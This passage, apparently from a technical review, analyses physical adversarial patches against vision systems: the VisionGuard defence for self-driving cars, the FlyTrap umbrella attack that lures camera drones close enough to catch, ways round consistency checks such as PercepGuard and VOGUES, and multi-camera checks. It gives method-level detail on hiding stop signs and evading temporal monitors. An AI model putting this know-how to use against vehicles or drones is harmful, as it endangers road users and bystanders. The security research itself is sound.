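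Whether a patch works also depends on how success is defined. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show pictures in which mean average precision fell almost to zero although the detector still drew a box on every person. The boxes were too small or broken into pieces to count as correct, but a car would probably still brake for them. Cao and colleagues count a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them.

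By this stricter standard, their attack succeeded in at most 52% of images against an unfamiliar detector, and at most 54% on unfamiliar datasets. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden, so the rate for any particular pedestrian could be much lower. For example, if each of five people in an image has a 15% chance of being hidden, independently of the others, the image has a 56% chance of counting as a success.

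Cao and colleagues also give one reason why patches fail at a distance. Researchers often train patches on pictures about 600 pixels across, while driving datasets use pictures of 1,200 or more. A pedestrian takes up a smaller part of the larger picture, and the patch has less influence on the result. To fix this, the team adds padding around training pictures so that people keep their original size in pixels after resizing.

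### VisionGuard: checking how the car moves

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defends against patches by exploiting their unreliability. (It is unrelated to the single-image detector of the same name.) If a detector finds a stop sign in some frames and misses it in others, the car may brake, release the brakes and brake again. VisionGuard looks for this uneven motion using GPS and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Because it doesn't examine the camera's images, it can in principle react to hiding, creating and misclassification attacks.

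As evidence that patches are unreliable, Han and colleagues reviewed demonstration videos of published attacks and noted periods in which the attacks failed. Even Eykholt's poster, which had a reported success rate of 100%, failed during the first three seconds of its video. For several other attacks, their table gives no such periods because they lacked the data.

They also drove a test vehicle at constant speed towards a stop sign from 50 metres away and measured the sign's size in 1,470 frames. The sign was small in most of them, whereas attackers who use EOT often sample sizes uniformly. If an attacker samples sizes evenly between the sign's width at 50 metres and its width at 5 metres, only 11% of the samples will be less than twice the smallest size. But the sign appears that small from 50 metres to 25, which is 56% of the approach from 50 metres to 5. Many attacks have this weakness,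 but an attacker can correct it by sampling distances evenly.

#### Estimating the actual motion

GPS and inertial readings are noisy, so VisionGuard first cleans them with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a prediction with a measurement. The state consists of the car's position $(x,y)$, speed $v$ and heading $\theta$. Assuming constant acceleration $a$ over a short interval $\Delta t$, the filter predicts

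$$x_t=x_{t-1}+v_{t-1}\Delta t\cos\theta+\tfrac12a\,\Delta t^2\cos\theta,\qquad v_t=v_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t$$

with a sine in place of the cosine for $y$. It then combines this prediction $s_{t|t-1}$ with the measurement $z_t$:

$$S^{KF}_t=K_tz_t+(I-K_tH)\,s_{t|t-1}$$

$H$ converts a state into the quantities that the sensors measure, and the Kalman gain $K_t$ sets how much weight the measurement gets. For example, if the filter predicts a speed of 10 m/s with a variance of 0.04 and GPS measures 10.6 m/s with a variance of 0.12, the gain is $0.04/(0.04+0.12)=0.25$. The corrected speed is then $0.25\times10.6+0.75\times10=10.15$ m/s.

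#### Two forecasts

VisionGuard then compares the corrected state with forecasts based only on the car's earlier motion. These come from an ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average), a statistical method for forecasting a series from its past values and past forecasting errors. In simplified form,

$$\hat S_t=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_iS^{KF}_{t-i}+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\psi_i\varepsilon_{t-i}$$

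where $\mu$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_{t-i}$ are the past errors, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are weights. Han and colleagues fitted the model to 100 simulated drives in which the car accelerated, held its speed, steered and braked smoothly.

The short-term forecast takes every fifth state from the last 25 frames and predicts one state. The long-term forecast uses the last five frames and predicts the next five. The names refer to how far ahead each forecast extends, although the short-term forecast uses the longer history. VisionGuard updates both every five frames.

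#### From a warning to an alarm

The distances between the corrected state and the two forecasts are called residuals:

$$r^{ST}_t=\lVert S^{KF}_t-S^{ST}_t\rVert,\qquad r^{LT}_t=\lVert S^{KF}_t-S^{LT}_t\rVert$$

A large residual is not enough for an alarm, because a car that brakes for a real sign also departs from its earlier motion. VisionGuard therefore works in stages:

1. In the normal state, it compares $r^{ST}_t$ with a threshold $w_1$ and $r^{LT}_t$ with a threshold $w_2$. If both residuals are too large, it enters a warning state that lasts up to $l$ steps.
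2. During the warning, it adds up both residuals at every step. The total is the accumulated residual.
3. If the total exceeds a third threshold, $h$, it declares an attack, and the car ignores further driving commands and makes a safe manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.
4. If the warning period ends first, it resets the total to zero and returns to normal.

Typical settings were $w_1=0.2$, $w_2=0.4$, $l=50$ and $h=10$. If the two residuals stayed at the warning thresholds, they would add 0.6 per step and trigger the alarm after 17 steps. When a car brakes smoothly for a real sign, the forecasts soon adjust and the residuals shrink, but if it keeps braking and releasing, the forecasts stay wrong and the total keeps rising.

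### Does success become exponentially unlikely?

Han and colleagues also present a theorem intended to show that a fixed patch can hardly ever succeed in every frame. Let $p$ be the probability that the detector still recognises the attacked object in a frame, so that the attack succeeds with probability $1-p$. For $N$ frames, the theorem gives

$$P_{\max}\le(1-p)^n,\qquad n=\frac{2N}{d}(r+1),\qquad r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln\bar d-\ln d}{\ln(1-p)-\ln(2-3p)}\right\rfloor$$

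Here $d$ is the picture's width in pixels, and $\bar d$ is the object's smallest width, when it first comes into view. The number $r$ is how many times the object's width can shrink by a certain factor as it goes from $d$ to $\bar d$.

Han and colleagues apply this to a video of 70 frames and call the chance of complete success extremely small. But the exponent is $n$, not $N$, and $n$ can be much smaller. For a picture 416 pixels wide, a sign that is 20 pixels wide at first and an attack that succeeds in 95% of frames, $r=4$ and $n=2\times70\times5/416\approx1.7$. Even if the theorem is correct, the upper bound on the chance of success in all 70 frames is therefore $0.95^{1.7}$, or about 92%. An exponent of 70 would require about 2,900 frames, more than a minute and a half of video at 30 frames a second.

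The proof also has a more basic problem. It obtains the probability of success in all frames by multiplying the probabilities for single frames, which is valid only if the frames are independent. For an attack that works in 95% of frames, the result depends heavily on this assumption:

| How the 70 frames are related | Chance of success in all 70 |
|---|---|
| Independent | $0.95^{70}\approx3\%$ |
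| Seven groups of ten, with the same result within each group | $0.95^{7}\approx70\%$ |
| All succeed or fail together | 95% |

Independence is unlikely here, as it was with the majority vote over video frames. When Lu and colleagues took several pictures in the same setting, they found that a detector's ordinary mistakes were fairly random, while the effects of an adversarial pattern were quite consistent.

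An attack can't succeed in every frame more often than it succeeds in the hardest one, whether or not the frames are independent. If a patch works 99% of the time at 5 metres but only 50% of the time at 40, the chance that it works throughout the approach is at most 50%. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on the patch's success rate at its worst distance, which an attacker can try to improve, and not on the number of frames.

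The proof also models distance unrealistically. It represents a more distant patch as $x+\gamma\delta$, where $x$ is the clean picture, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\gamma$ a number below one. This makes the pattern fainter but leaves the object the same size. In reality both shrink together, and the pattern loses fine detail before it loses its broad colours. A coarse pattern can therefore survive at distances where a fine one disappears, as happened in the 2017 tests on A4 paper.

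An attacker doesn't need to succeed in every frame. Suppose a car brakes only after detecting a sign in three consecutive frames. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of three consecutive detections within 70 frames is about 6%. Without three in a row, the car drives on smoothly, so VisionGuard has no uneven motion to detect even though the detections flicker.

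### Tests in simulation and on a campus road

Han and colleagues tested VisionGuard in two driving simulators with attacks that hid stop signs, changed their labels or created false ones, and with a 3D object designed to fool cameras and lidar together. They ran each attack ten times in clear weather, and VisionGuard detected all of them. It also detected three of the attacks in all eight variations of the default scene, which included rain, fog, twilight, a damaged road surface and a different map.

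For a comparison with other defences, the team recorded 45 ten-second runs using two attacks. SLAP, originally designed for a projector, hid the stop sign, while ShapeShifter made it look like a speed-limit sign. DetectorGuard is a defence against patches that hide objects.

| Defence | SLAP runs detected | ShapeShifter runs detected | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 71.1% | 0% | 117.2 ms |
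| PercepGuard | 0% | 100% | 32 ms |
| VisionGuard | 100% | 100% | 3.1 ms |

PercepGuard's 0% is expected, because it checks bounding boxes and a hidden sign has none. Its 100% against ShapeShifter is more surprising, since a stop sign and a speed-limit sign move through the picture in the same way. The scoring may explain this result, because an alarm in any one of a run's 100 frames counted as a detection. A defence with a false alarm rate of 5% per frame would flag 99% of such runs by chance if its errors were independent. The comparison gives no false alarm rates, so it is unclear whether PercepGuard recognised the attack.

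VisionGuard's average detection times were 6.5 seconds for SLAP and 5.0 seconds for ShapeShifter. These times evidently count from the start of the run, since in another simulated test the alarms came at frames 65 and 50 of a recording with ten frames a second. For SLAP, the warning came at frame 35 and the alarm three seconds later. A car at 30 mph travels 40 metres in those three seconds and could easily pass the sign. Some delay is unavoidable because VisionGuard can't detect anything until the car drives unevenly.

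The length of the warning period also has to suit the car's speed. Han and colleagues tested this with 20 attacked and 20 benign runs for each setting:

| Initial speed | Warning period | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 80 steps | 95% | 0% |
| 45 km/h | 100 steps | 100% | 0% |
| 45 km/h | 120 steps | 100% | 10% |
| 90 km/h | 30 steps | 95% | 0% |
| 90 km/h | 50 steps | 100% | 0% |
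| 90 km/h | 70 steps | 100% | 5% |

For each speed, the team found a setting that scored perfectly, but they scored it on the same runs they had used to find it. In other results, varying the threshold for the accumulated residual gave an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the attack and conditions. An AUC below 1 means that no single threshold separates every attacked run from every benign one.

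The road tests used a small unmanned vehicle on a closed campus road. The vehicle had no GPS, so the team got its position from a detailed map and an inertial sensor. It started 10 metres from printed stop signs at 5 m/s. VisionGuard detected the attack in all 30 runs, with signs on either side of the road, and in 15 further scenarios with one or two pedestrians walking nearby. Clean signs caused no false alarms on the left and one in 30 runs (3.3%) on the right.

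Detecting all 30 attacks is encouraging, but a defence that detects only 91% of attacks would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. One false alarm in 30 is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 15%. The alarm came at frame 40, or 1.3 seconds into the run at 30 frames a second. At a steady 5 m/s, the vehicle would then have been 3.3 metres from the sign and could still have stopped with fairly firm braking.

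The other false alarms occurred because VisionGuard detects an effect on the car that can have causes other than a patch. Heavy rain and dense fog in the simulator, and a very bumpy road in the physical tests, made the sign detector unreliable and affected the car as an attack would. An alarm may still be useful in such cases, since a car that can't detect signs reliably should slow down, but it isn't evidence of a patch. Han and colleagues recommend better perception models and software that removes rain and fog from images.

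### A sign that stays hidden

If a patch hides a stop sign for the whole approach, the car moves exactly as it would on a road without one. Its speed doesn't fluctuate, so the forecasts are accurate, the residuals stay small, and no choice of thresholds can expose the attack. A false label that never changes can also produce smooth motion. For example, if the detector continuously registers a false stop sign, the car brakes just as it would for a real one.

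VisionGuard is therefore most effective against weak attacks and least effective against the most dangerous kind. It is also weak against an attack that fails only at moments that don't matter to the attacker. If the detector finds the sign just as the car passes it, the braking may not last long enough to build up a large residual.

Han and colleagues recognise that an attacker could try to make a patch more stable, but they did not build such a patch. They argue that nobody has a satisfactory way to make a patch that works without interruption. To analyse an attacker who knows VisionGuard's settings, they vary $h$, $w_2$ and $l$ while using existing attacks. This shows how sensitive the defence is to its settings, but not what happens when someone optimises a patch to keep the car's motion smooth. An attacker could do that without modelling the car, by penalising changes in the detector's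 output between successive simulated distances.

Repeating the experiments with such a patch may be difficult. The code for *VisionGuard* (2024) comes with saved sensor data, but this data can't show how a car would react to a patch that was absent from the original drive. The developers say LGSVL, the simulator they mainly used, is no longer maintained and that they can't provide a way to insert new adversarial signs into its maps.

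The defence also assumes that the attacker uses a stationary patch, not a screen or projector. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker who has a projector and knows how long the warning period lasts could wait for it to end and then project the pattern again. They also assume that GPS and inertial readings are trustworthy, although other researchers have shown that GPS signals can be forged.

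An attacker could even aim to make detections flicker. VisionGuard responds to an alarm by overriding the planner and stopping the car, so a crude patch that causes flickering could be enough to stop traffic on a fast road. Such a patch would be easier to make than one that hides a sign from every distance.

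## An attack built to stay consistent over time: FlyTrap

VisionGuard relies on patches having an intermittent effect. *FlyTrap*, an attack that a team at the University of California, Irvine described in September 2025, needs a steady effect to work. It targets camera drones that follow a person automatically. The person opens an umbrella with a computed pattern and points it at the drone, causing the drone to miscalculate the distance and fly closer. The team tested the attack against PercepGuard, VOGUES and VisionGuard.

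Once the drone is close enough, the person can catch it with a net from about 9 metres, disturb its stereo camera with projectors from about 6 metres, or hit it from half a metre. Making the drone lose its target would achieve less, because the operator could select the person again. The team points out that the person with the umbrella could be a criminal evading the police or someone trying to stop a stalker.

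### How a smaller box brings the drone closer

A drone that follows a person typically uses a single-object tracker. The user selects the person in one image, called the template, and the tracker looks for that person in each new image. It returns several candidate boxes with confidence scores, and the controller uses the box with the highest score. The controller steers to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size as in the template. In the common design the team studied, the size of the box is the only measure of distance, so the drone advances when the box shrinks.

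Let $s_h$ be the person's height, $s_u$ the umbrella's width, $d_0$ the starting distance and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. The box is at first $fs_h/d_0$ pixels long. If the attack makes it cover only a fraction $r$ of the umbrella's width, its length at distance $d$ is $rfs_u/d$. The drone stops when the two are equal:

$$\frac{r f s_u}{d}=\frac{f s_h}{d_0}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\lambda\, r\, d_0,\qquad \lambda=\frac{s_u}{s_h}$$

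Suppose the umbrella is 0.6 times as wide as the person is tall, and the drone starts 12 metres away. If the box covers half of the umbrella's width, the drone comes to 3.6 metres and stops there. To bring it within half a metre, the fraction has to fall to about 0.07. (The paper elsewhere defines $r$ as a ratio of areas, which gives different distances. A box with half the umbrella's area still has about 71% of its width.)

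A wrong box in a single frame has almost no effect. At 20 frames a second, a drone flying at 5 metres a second moves only 25 centimetres before the next box arrives. If that box is correct, it is slightly larger than the template, so the controller backs the drone away again.

A single very large error can also fail, because the tracker searches only near its previous box, in an area whose size depends on that box. Three of the four trackers that the team attacked are based on *SiamRPN*. *Banshee* (2026), a study of attacking visual tracking with sound, explains that SiamRPN also penalises candidates that are far from the centre of the search area or differ sharply in scale from the previous frame. The controller also ignores boxes with low confidence. The attacker therefore needs a long run of moderate errors in high-confidence boxes.

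Other attacks on drone trackers don't have this property. The digital attack in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) pulls the tracker's box off its target within a few frames, and the box then keeps jumping between parts of the background. This ruins the tracking, but it would not draw a drone steadily forwards, and a check over time would probably detect the jumps.

To get a steady pull, the *FlyTrap* team simulates the whole approach. It takes a recorded image, generates closer and closer views of the same scene, adds the umbrella to each and optimises one pattern for all of them. At each simulated distance $d_t$, the box must be small enough to bring the drone to the next one:

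$$r_t\le\frac{d_{t+1}}{\lambda\, d_0}$$

In the example, this limit is 0.83 for reaching 6 metres and 0.42 for reaching 3 metres. The resulting pattern has a cascading structure, and the tracker's box covers less and less of it as the drone approaches.

### Choosing one false account for every model

Any fraction below the limit would bring the drone closer, so the attacker has a range to choose from. Setting every fraction to zero would pull the drone in most strongly, but the attacker would lose control over how the box behaves. A component called the attack target generator uses the range to choose errors that should pass a consistency check.

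For each simulated distance, the generator first sets the box that the tracker should return. The box sits at the centre of the umbrella, has the proportions of a person and shrinks about as fast as it would if the person were walking away. If the defence uses other models, the generator sets matching targets for them. An object detector should find a person in the same box. A pose estimator, which locates a person's head, limbs and joints, should find the pose that the person held just before opening the umbrella.

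The optimiser then looks for a pattern $A$ that brings all the models close to these targets. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_A\;\mathbb E\Big[w_1\lVert P_t-P^*_t\rVert-w_2\log s_t+w_3\lVert H_t-H^*\rVert+w_4\,\mathrm{TV}(A)\Big]$$

averaged over video frames, simulated distances and random changes in viewpoint and lighting, as in EOT. $P_t$ is the predicted box, $P^*_t$ its target and $s_t$ the confidence score. $H_t$ is the pose estimator's map of likely joint positions, and $H^*$ is the map from before the umbrella opened. The last term penalises abrupt colour changes. For a defence with a detector, the first two terms apply to the detector as well.

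In FlyTrap, the attacker picks one false account of the scene and pushes both sides of the comparison towards it, which reduces their disagreement. The adaptive attack on PercepGuard instead added a term for the alarm itself. FlyTrap's approach needs gradients only from the vision models, not from the rules that compare their outputs, but the attacker has to guess which account will pass the check.

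The team sorts defences into three classes by the evidence they use, and ran one defence from each:

| Evidence | Defence | Planned way round it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked model's own boxes | PercepGuard | boxes with a person's proportions | yes, on recorded video |
| The attacked model's own boxes | PhyScout | false feature points inside the box | no |
| Additional visual models | VOGUES | a false human pose | yes, on recorded video |
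| Additional visual models | PhySense | false human behaviour | no |
| The vehicle's motion | VisionGuard | gradual shrinking | yes, in a simulator |

The recordings were six videos of people and places that also appeared in the training data, with the umbrella's pattern added digitally. The drone in a recording does not react to the attack, so PercepGuard and VOGUES never processed the images a drone would record as the umbrella drew it closer.

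### PercepGuard and a label that stays true

The team used the released version of PercepGuard's movement network, gave it the last ten boxes and counted an alarm whenever it returned a class other than "pedestrian". It raised alarms in 0.7% of cases during ordinary tracking, 60.7% during an attack without the target generator and 2.8% during an attack with it.

Adding the constraint to evade PercepGuard did not weaken the attack on average. The team scores an attack by the share of frames in which the box is small enough, has high enough confidence and lies entirely inside the umbrella, averaged over thresholds from lenient to strict. The average score over the four trackers was 53.6% without the constraint and 57.3% with it.

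But this setting is hard for PercepGuard because the drone is following a person, so the label "person" remains true throughout. The attacker only has to keep the false box looking like a pedestrian's. Muller and colleagues had already found this gap when they moved a vehicle's tracked box sideways, as if it were changing lanes, and PercepGuard detected none of those attacks. The low alarm rate is therefore good evidence that a pattern can control a box's shape over many frames, but we can't infer much from it about whether the same method could disguise a van as a pedestrian.

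PhyScout also checks whether points inside a box move consistently. *FlyTrap* argues that an attacker could include suitable points in the pattern, but does not test this.

### VOGUES: an object and its parts

VOGUES is harder to satisfy, because the attacker has to fool several networks at once. For each frame it works as follows:

1. It crops out each person or vehicle.
2. A pose estimator finds the object's parts.
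3. VOGUES draws a box around each set of parts and tries to pair it with one of the tracker's boxes. The two must have the same class and an overlap ratio of at least 0.5. If any box or set of parts remains without a partner, VOGUES raises an alarm.
4. If the pairing succeeds, a recurrent network predicts from earlier frames how the parts should have moved. VOGUES raises an alarm if the actual parts don't fit the prediction.

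The pairing exposes a hijacked tracker because the false box contains no parts and the real parts have no box around them. The fourth step defends against attackers who move the parts along with the box, because the resulting poses tend to have stretched or missing limbs.

Against attackers unaware of it, VOGUES detected over 99% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones. Its false positive rate was 1.78% on driving videos and 2.98% on surveillance images. (Muller and colleagues also give an overall rate of 3.29%, which can't be right, since a combined rate has to lie between the two.)

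How well VOGUES resisted adaptive attackers depended on how they delivered the pattern. In digital tests without physical limits, a pattern that evaded VOGUES always existed, though it changed each pixel by an average of 127 out of 255 brightness levels. The paper's abstract says that such patterns must be 30 times stronger than those of earlier attacks, while the body gives 49.9%. Muller and colleagues then ran 40 simulated drives in which the attacker could alter only surfaces that a projector could reach, but with unlimited brightness. The success rate fell by only 15%. In real tests, where other light washed out the projected patterns, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker. Much of its apparent robustness in the physical world therefore came from the limited brightness of projectors.

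An umbrella avoids that weakness because its pattern is printed in ink, which daylight makes easier to see. The umbrella also hides the person's real head and limbs, which removes one of the two contradictions, and its pattern can supply false body parts to remove the other. People may notice the strong patterns needed to evade VOGUES, as Muller and colleagues expected, without finding them suspicious. When the *FlyTrap* team asked 200 people which of nine umbrellas was the most suspicious, only ten chose the adversarial one.

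#### What happened when the umbrella met VOGUES

The team had to adapt VOGUES to a single tracked person and retrain its recurrent network, which Muller and colleagues had not released. The table shows how often VOGUES raised an alarm, along with the attack's score before and after the team tailored it to VOGUES:

| Tracker | Alarms: ordinary umbrella | Alarms: plain attack | Alarms: tailored attack | Score: plain attack | Score: tailored attack |
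|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 51.6% | 93.7% | 32.4% | 78.7% | 69.4% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 75.6% | 89.3% | 77.9% | 35.6% | 41.4% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 73.0% | 91.4% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 65.1% | 80.8% | 44.8% | 49.1% | 40.5% |
| Average | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% | 53.6% | 48.0% |

The tailored attack set off alarms 52.4% of the time, compared with an average of 3.7% when nobody held an umbrella, so it did not evade VOGUES in any ordinary sense. The team attributes this to the pattern not fooling the detector reliably from frame to frame and video to video. Making several models agree was evidently harder than making one model's boxes look natural.

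The team argues that because an ordinary umbrella sets off even more alarms, a defender who loosened VOGUES enough to tolerate umbrellas would also let most of these attacks through. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep following people in the rain. If the drone can stop and hover when VOGUES raises an alarm, false alarms from umbrellas are a nuisance but not a danger, and the original settings would still interrupt many attacks. However, anyone with an umbrella could then stop the drone from following them.

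The paper reports the scores and alarm rates separately, but not the share of frames in which the attack both worked and went unnoticed. If success and detection were independent, that share would be $0.694\times(1-0.324)\approx47\%$ for MixFormer and $0.414\times(1-0.779)\approx9\%$ for SiamRPN with AlexNet. The real figures could be higher, because a frame that fools the tracker well may also fool the detector, or lower, because a very small box may be harder to match with a plausible set of limbs.

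The team did not test PhySense, the other defence in this class. The generator could in principle produce a target for PhySense's 3D-box network, as it did for the pose estimator, but it would also have to imitate a person's texture without gradients to guide it.

### VisionGuard and a smooth approach

*FlyTrap* tested VisionGuard with a simulated drone, sending position commands 20 times a second to reproduce an ordinary flight and an attacked one. Each recording had about 130 samples, taken a tenth of a second apart. The attacked flight did not set off an alarm at any warning threshold tested, while the ordinary flight did at some of them.

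One attacked flight of 13 seconds is a very small sample, and the team appears to have commanded the drone's path directly instead of letting a tracker's errors produce it. The test therefore shows that VisionGuard accepts a smooth approach, but it doesn't show that an umbrella produces one. The reasoning behind the test is still sound, because a single-object tracker ties each box to the previous one, so its errors tend to be smoother than the flickering detections that VisionGuard relies on.

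### Physical trials

The team printed umbrellas for its physical trials, first using a drone that it had built itself. For safety, nobody flew this drone. An operator carried it towards the umbrella until the tracker's box had grown back to its original size, the point at which an autonomous drone should stop. The team did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres:

| Pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
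|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, simulated approach | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, simulated approach | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MixFormer, no simulated approach | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, no simulated approach | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet, no simulated approach | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet, no simulated approach | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The 9-metre column means little, because four of the seven trials began within 9 metres if the starting distances were a metre apart. The half-metre column is much more informative. Patterns optimised over a simulated approach brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, and the other patterns never did. This matches the formula, in which a box that always covers the same fraction of the umbrella leaves the drone at a fixed distance.

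The commercial drones did fly, ten times each. The team did not know which models they used:

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

With ten flights, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The effect seems to come from the pattern, because none of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests. The team suspects that the Mini 4 Pro checks the state of its tracking and that the two smaller drones don't.

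Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person, and the team had optimised it against MixFormer without simulating the drone's approach. In digital tests, patterns made this way scored an average of 13.1% on trackers other than the one they targeted, while patterns optimised with a simulated approach scored 4.0%. The patterns that pull a drone closest therefore depend most on the attacker knowing its tracker.

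None of the reported physical trials used a pattern from the target generator. For the printed umbrellas, the team asked for the smallest possible box at every distance, which gives up control over consistency. On one DJI flight, the drone moved forwards at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5 metres a second, and the smaller drones also rushed towards the umbrella. VisionGuard might well have detected these sudden dashes. The evidence that a physical pattern can satisfy temporal checks is therefore indirect, because the patterns that passed a check were digital ones tested on recorded video, and the printed patterns moved drones with no check running.

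### Countermeasures and replies

*FlyTrap* does not propose a finished defence. The team considers both training models on adversarial examples and using certified defences, which guarantee correct results against attacks up to a given size, but knows of none for single-object trackers. The team thinks filtering the images would not help, because an attacker can use EOT to optimise a pattern that survives the filter. One existing method for trackers uses gradients to clean each image repeatedly, which is too slow for a drone in flight, so the team concludes that future defences need to be faster.

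In a February announcement, UC Irvine (2026) says the team informed DJI and HoverAir of the vulnerabilities. The announcement includes no response from either company. It quotes lead author Shaoyuan Xie as saying that the use of autonomous drones in public, or for critical security and law enforcement, "should be reconsidered".

### From a drone to a car

The closest equivalent on the road is a car that keeps a constant gap to the vehicle ahead. If it judged the gap only by the width of the bounding box around that vehicle, the same formula would apply. A pattern that made the box cover only 60% of a van's width would shorten a 30-metre gap to 18 metres. Patches such as π-Jack have already distorted single-camera distance estimates by more than that.

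The attack is harder on a car for several reasons. A single-object tracker looks for one person near the last box, while a car's detector usually searches the whole picture again in every frame. The umbrella can hide a person completely, and the team found that crouching behind it to hide the whole body improved the results. A patch on the back of a van leaves the wheels, roof and edges visible, so it has to suppress the correct box as well as produce a smaller one. An error in one object's distance also has less effect on a car that plans around many objects than on a drone that only follows one.

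The attacker's knowledge matters in both cases because the target generator needs access to every model it aligns, including those the defence adds. *FlyTrap* argues that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its software, and the same is true of a car. But its results on commercial drones came from a simpler pattern that happened to transfer. A pattern that must fool an unknown detector and an unknown pose estimator in the same way would have to transfer to both.

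The attack also depends on the system having no independent measurement of distance. A lidar or radar that detected the umbrella would measure its true distance. If the size of the box implied 12 metres but the lidar measured 4, a check could raise an alarm however smoothly the box had changed. The attacker would then have to falsify the lidar's measurement too, which a printed pattern alone cannot do.

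## Several cameras, and robots that move for another look

Like lidar, a second camera can provide an independent measurement. It records the same object from another direction, where a patch may no longer work. A robot with one camera can get a second view by moving. The protection this gives depends on how much the views differ and how the system uses them.

### Projecting an object from one view into another

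To compare two cameras, a check has to work out where an object in one picture should appear in the other. For points on a flat surface, such as a road, a fixed formula is enough. A point at $(x,y)$ in the first picture appears in the second at

$$x'=\frac{p_{11}x+p_{12}y+p_{13}}{p_{31}x+p_{32}y+1},\qquad y'=\frac{p_{21}x+p_{22}y+p_{23}}{p_{31}x+p_{32}y+1}$$

The eight numbers $p$ depend on the cameras' positions relative to the surface. Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs are enough to calculate $p$. A check could take the point where a pedestrian's feet touch the road in the left picture, calculate the matching point in the right picture, and raise an alarm if the right camera's detector reports nobody near that point.

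Finding a point above the road in a second camera's picture also requires the point's distance. If two parallel cameras are a distance $B$ apart, a point at distance $Z$ shifts sideways by $fB/Z$ pixels between their pictures, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000 and the cameras are 70 centimetres apart, the shift is 70 pixels at 10 metres and 35 pixels at 20 metres. Without the distance, the matching box could be anywhere along a line in the second picture, and another pedestrian on that line could be mistaken for a hidden one.

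A longer baseline (the distance between the cameras) makes the two views more different, so it is harder to fool both with one pattern. It also reduces the area near the cameras that both cover, and it causes more disagreements when there is no attack, because a parked van may block one camera's view of a pedestrian but not the other's. The check has to allow for such cases to avoid false alarms, but if it ignores every disagreement near a parked van, an attacker can hide a pedestrian there.

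### How quickly patches weaken with angle

Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, measured how much strength a patch loses when the camera's angle changes. They optimised a patch to hide people from YOLOv2, added it digitally to one view and used the formula above to carry it into the others. Their first test used Wildtrack, a set of pedestrian recordings from seven cameras. The table gives the share of people detected, counting only those visible in both the reference view and the view being tested:

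| View | Without patch | With patch | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 17.4% | 1.0% | 94% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 15.9% | 48% |
| 6 | 7.6% | 4.0% | 47% |
| 7 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 84% |
| 5 (second reference) | 43.4% | 9.7% | 78% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 20.9% | 9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 10.3% | 58% |

The patch was weaker in the other views than in the two reference views, except in view 7, where it did slightly better than in the second reference view. But YOLOv2 missed most people even without a patch, so distance and crowding may account for some of the variation.

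To isolate the effect of angle, the team photographed 18 people from seven angles and two distances. Without a patch, YOLOv2 detected everyone. The team then tested one patch optimised only for the reference angle of 90° and another optimised for 90° and 60° together:

| Camera angle | Hidden by the one-angle patch | Hidden by the two-angle patch |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 29% | 35% |
| 30° | 25% | 28% |
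| 60° | 8% | 0% |
| 90° (reference) | 61% | 72% |
| 120° | 7% | 4% |
| 150° | 7% | 18% |
| 175° | 17% | 17% |

Moving the camera by 30° cut the one-angle patch's success from 61% to 7% or 8%. Its partial recovery at 5° is odd, since a flat patch is almost edge-on there. The projection may have distorted the picture. The percentages are also rough, since there were at most 36 photographs per angle. The two-angle patch hid nobody at 60°, although the team had optimised it for that angle, so adding a view to the training data doesn't guarantee success from that view.

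Tarchoun and colleagues argue that an attacker facing several cameras has to fool the detector in every view, so a patch is limited by the view in which it works worst. This is true if the system raises an alarm whenever one camera's result differs from the others. If the system takes a majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only most of the cameras.

Surveillance cameras around a square can easily view a person from directions 30° apart, but the front cameras of a car can't. At 20 metres, two cameras 70 centimetres apart view an object from directions that differ by only 2°. The cameras would have to be more than 10 metres apart for a 30° difference. A moving car can view an object from more varied directions over time. A sign 3 metres to the side of its path is 6° off the direction of travel at 30 metres and 31° off at 5 metres.

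### A patch made for three cameras

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch designed for a set of cameras, unlike the patches in those tests. The method, Transcender-MC, creates a false person, car, traffic light or stop sign. At each step of the optimisation, it places the patch on a 3D model of a barrel, sign or billboard and renders it from three positions in a row. It varies the spacing and adjusts the patch to work from all three positions.

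For the physical test, the team put three cameras in a row, 70 centimetres apart, and displayed the patterns on a screen in front of the middle one. Each camera fed its own copy of YOLOv3. The team compared Transcender-MC with ShapeShifter, which optimises for a single camera, using hundreds of patterns per method at three distances:

| Method | Fooled at least one camera | Fooled all three |
|---|---|---|
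| ShapeShifter | 51% | 22% |
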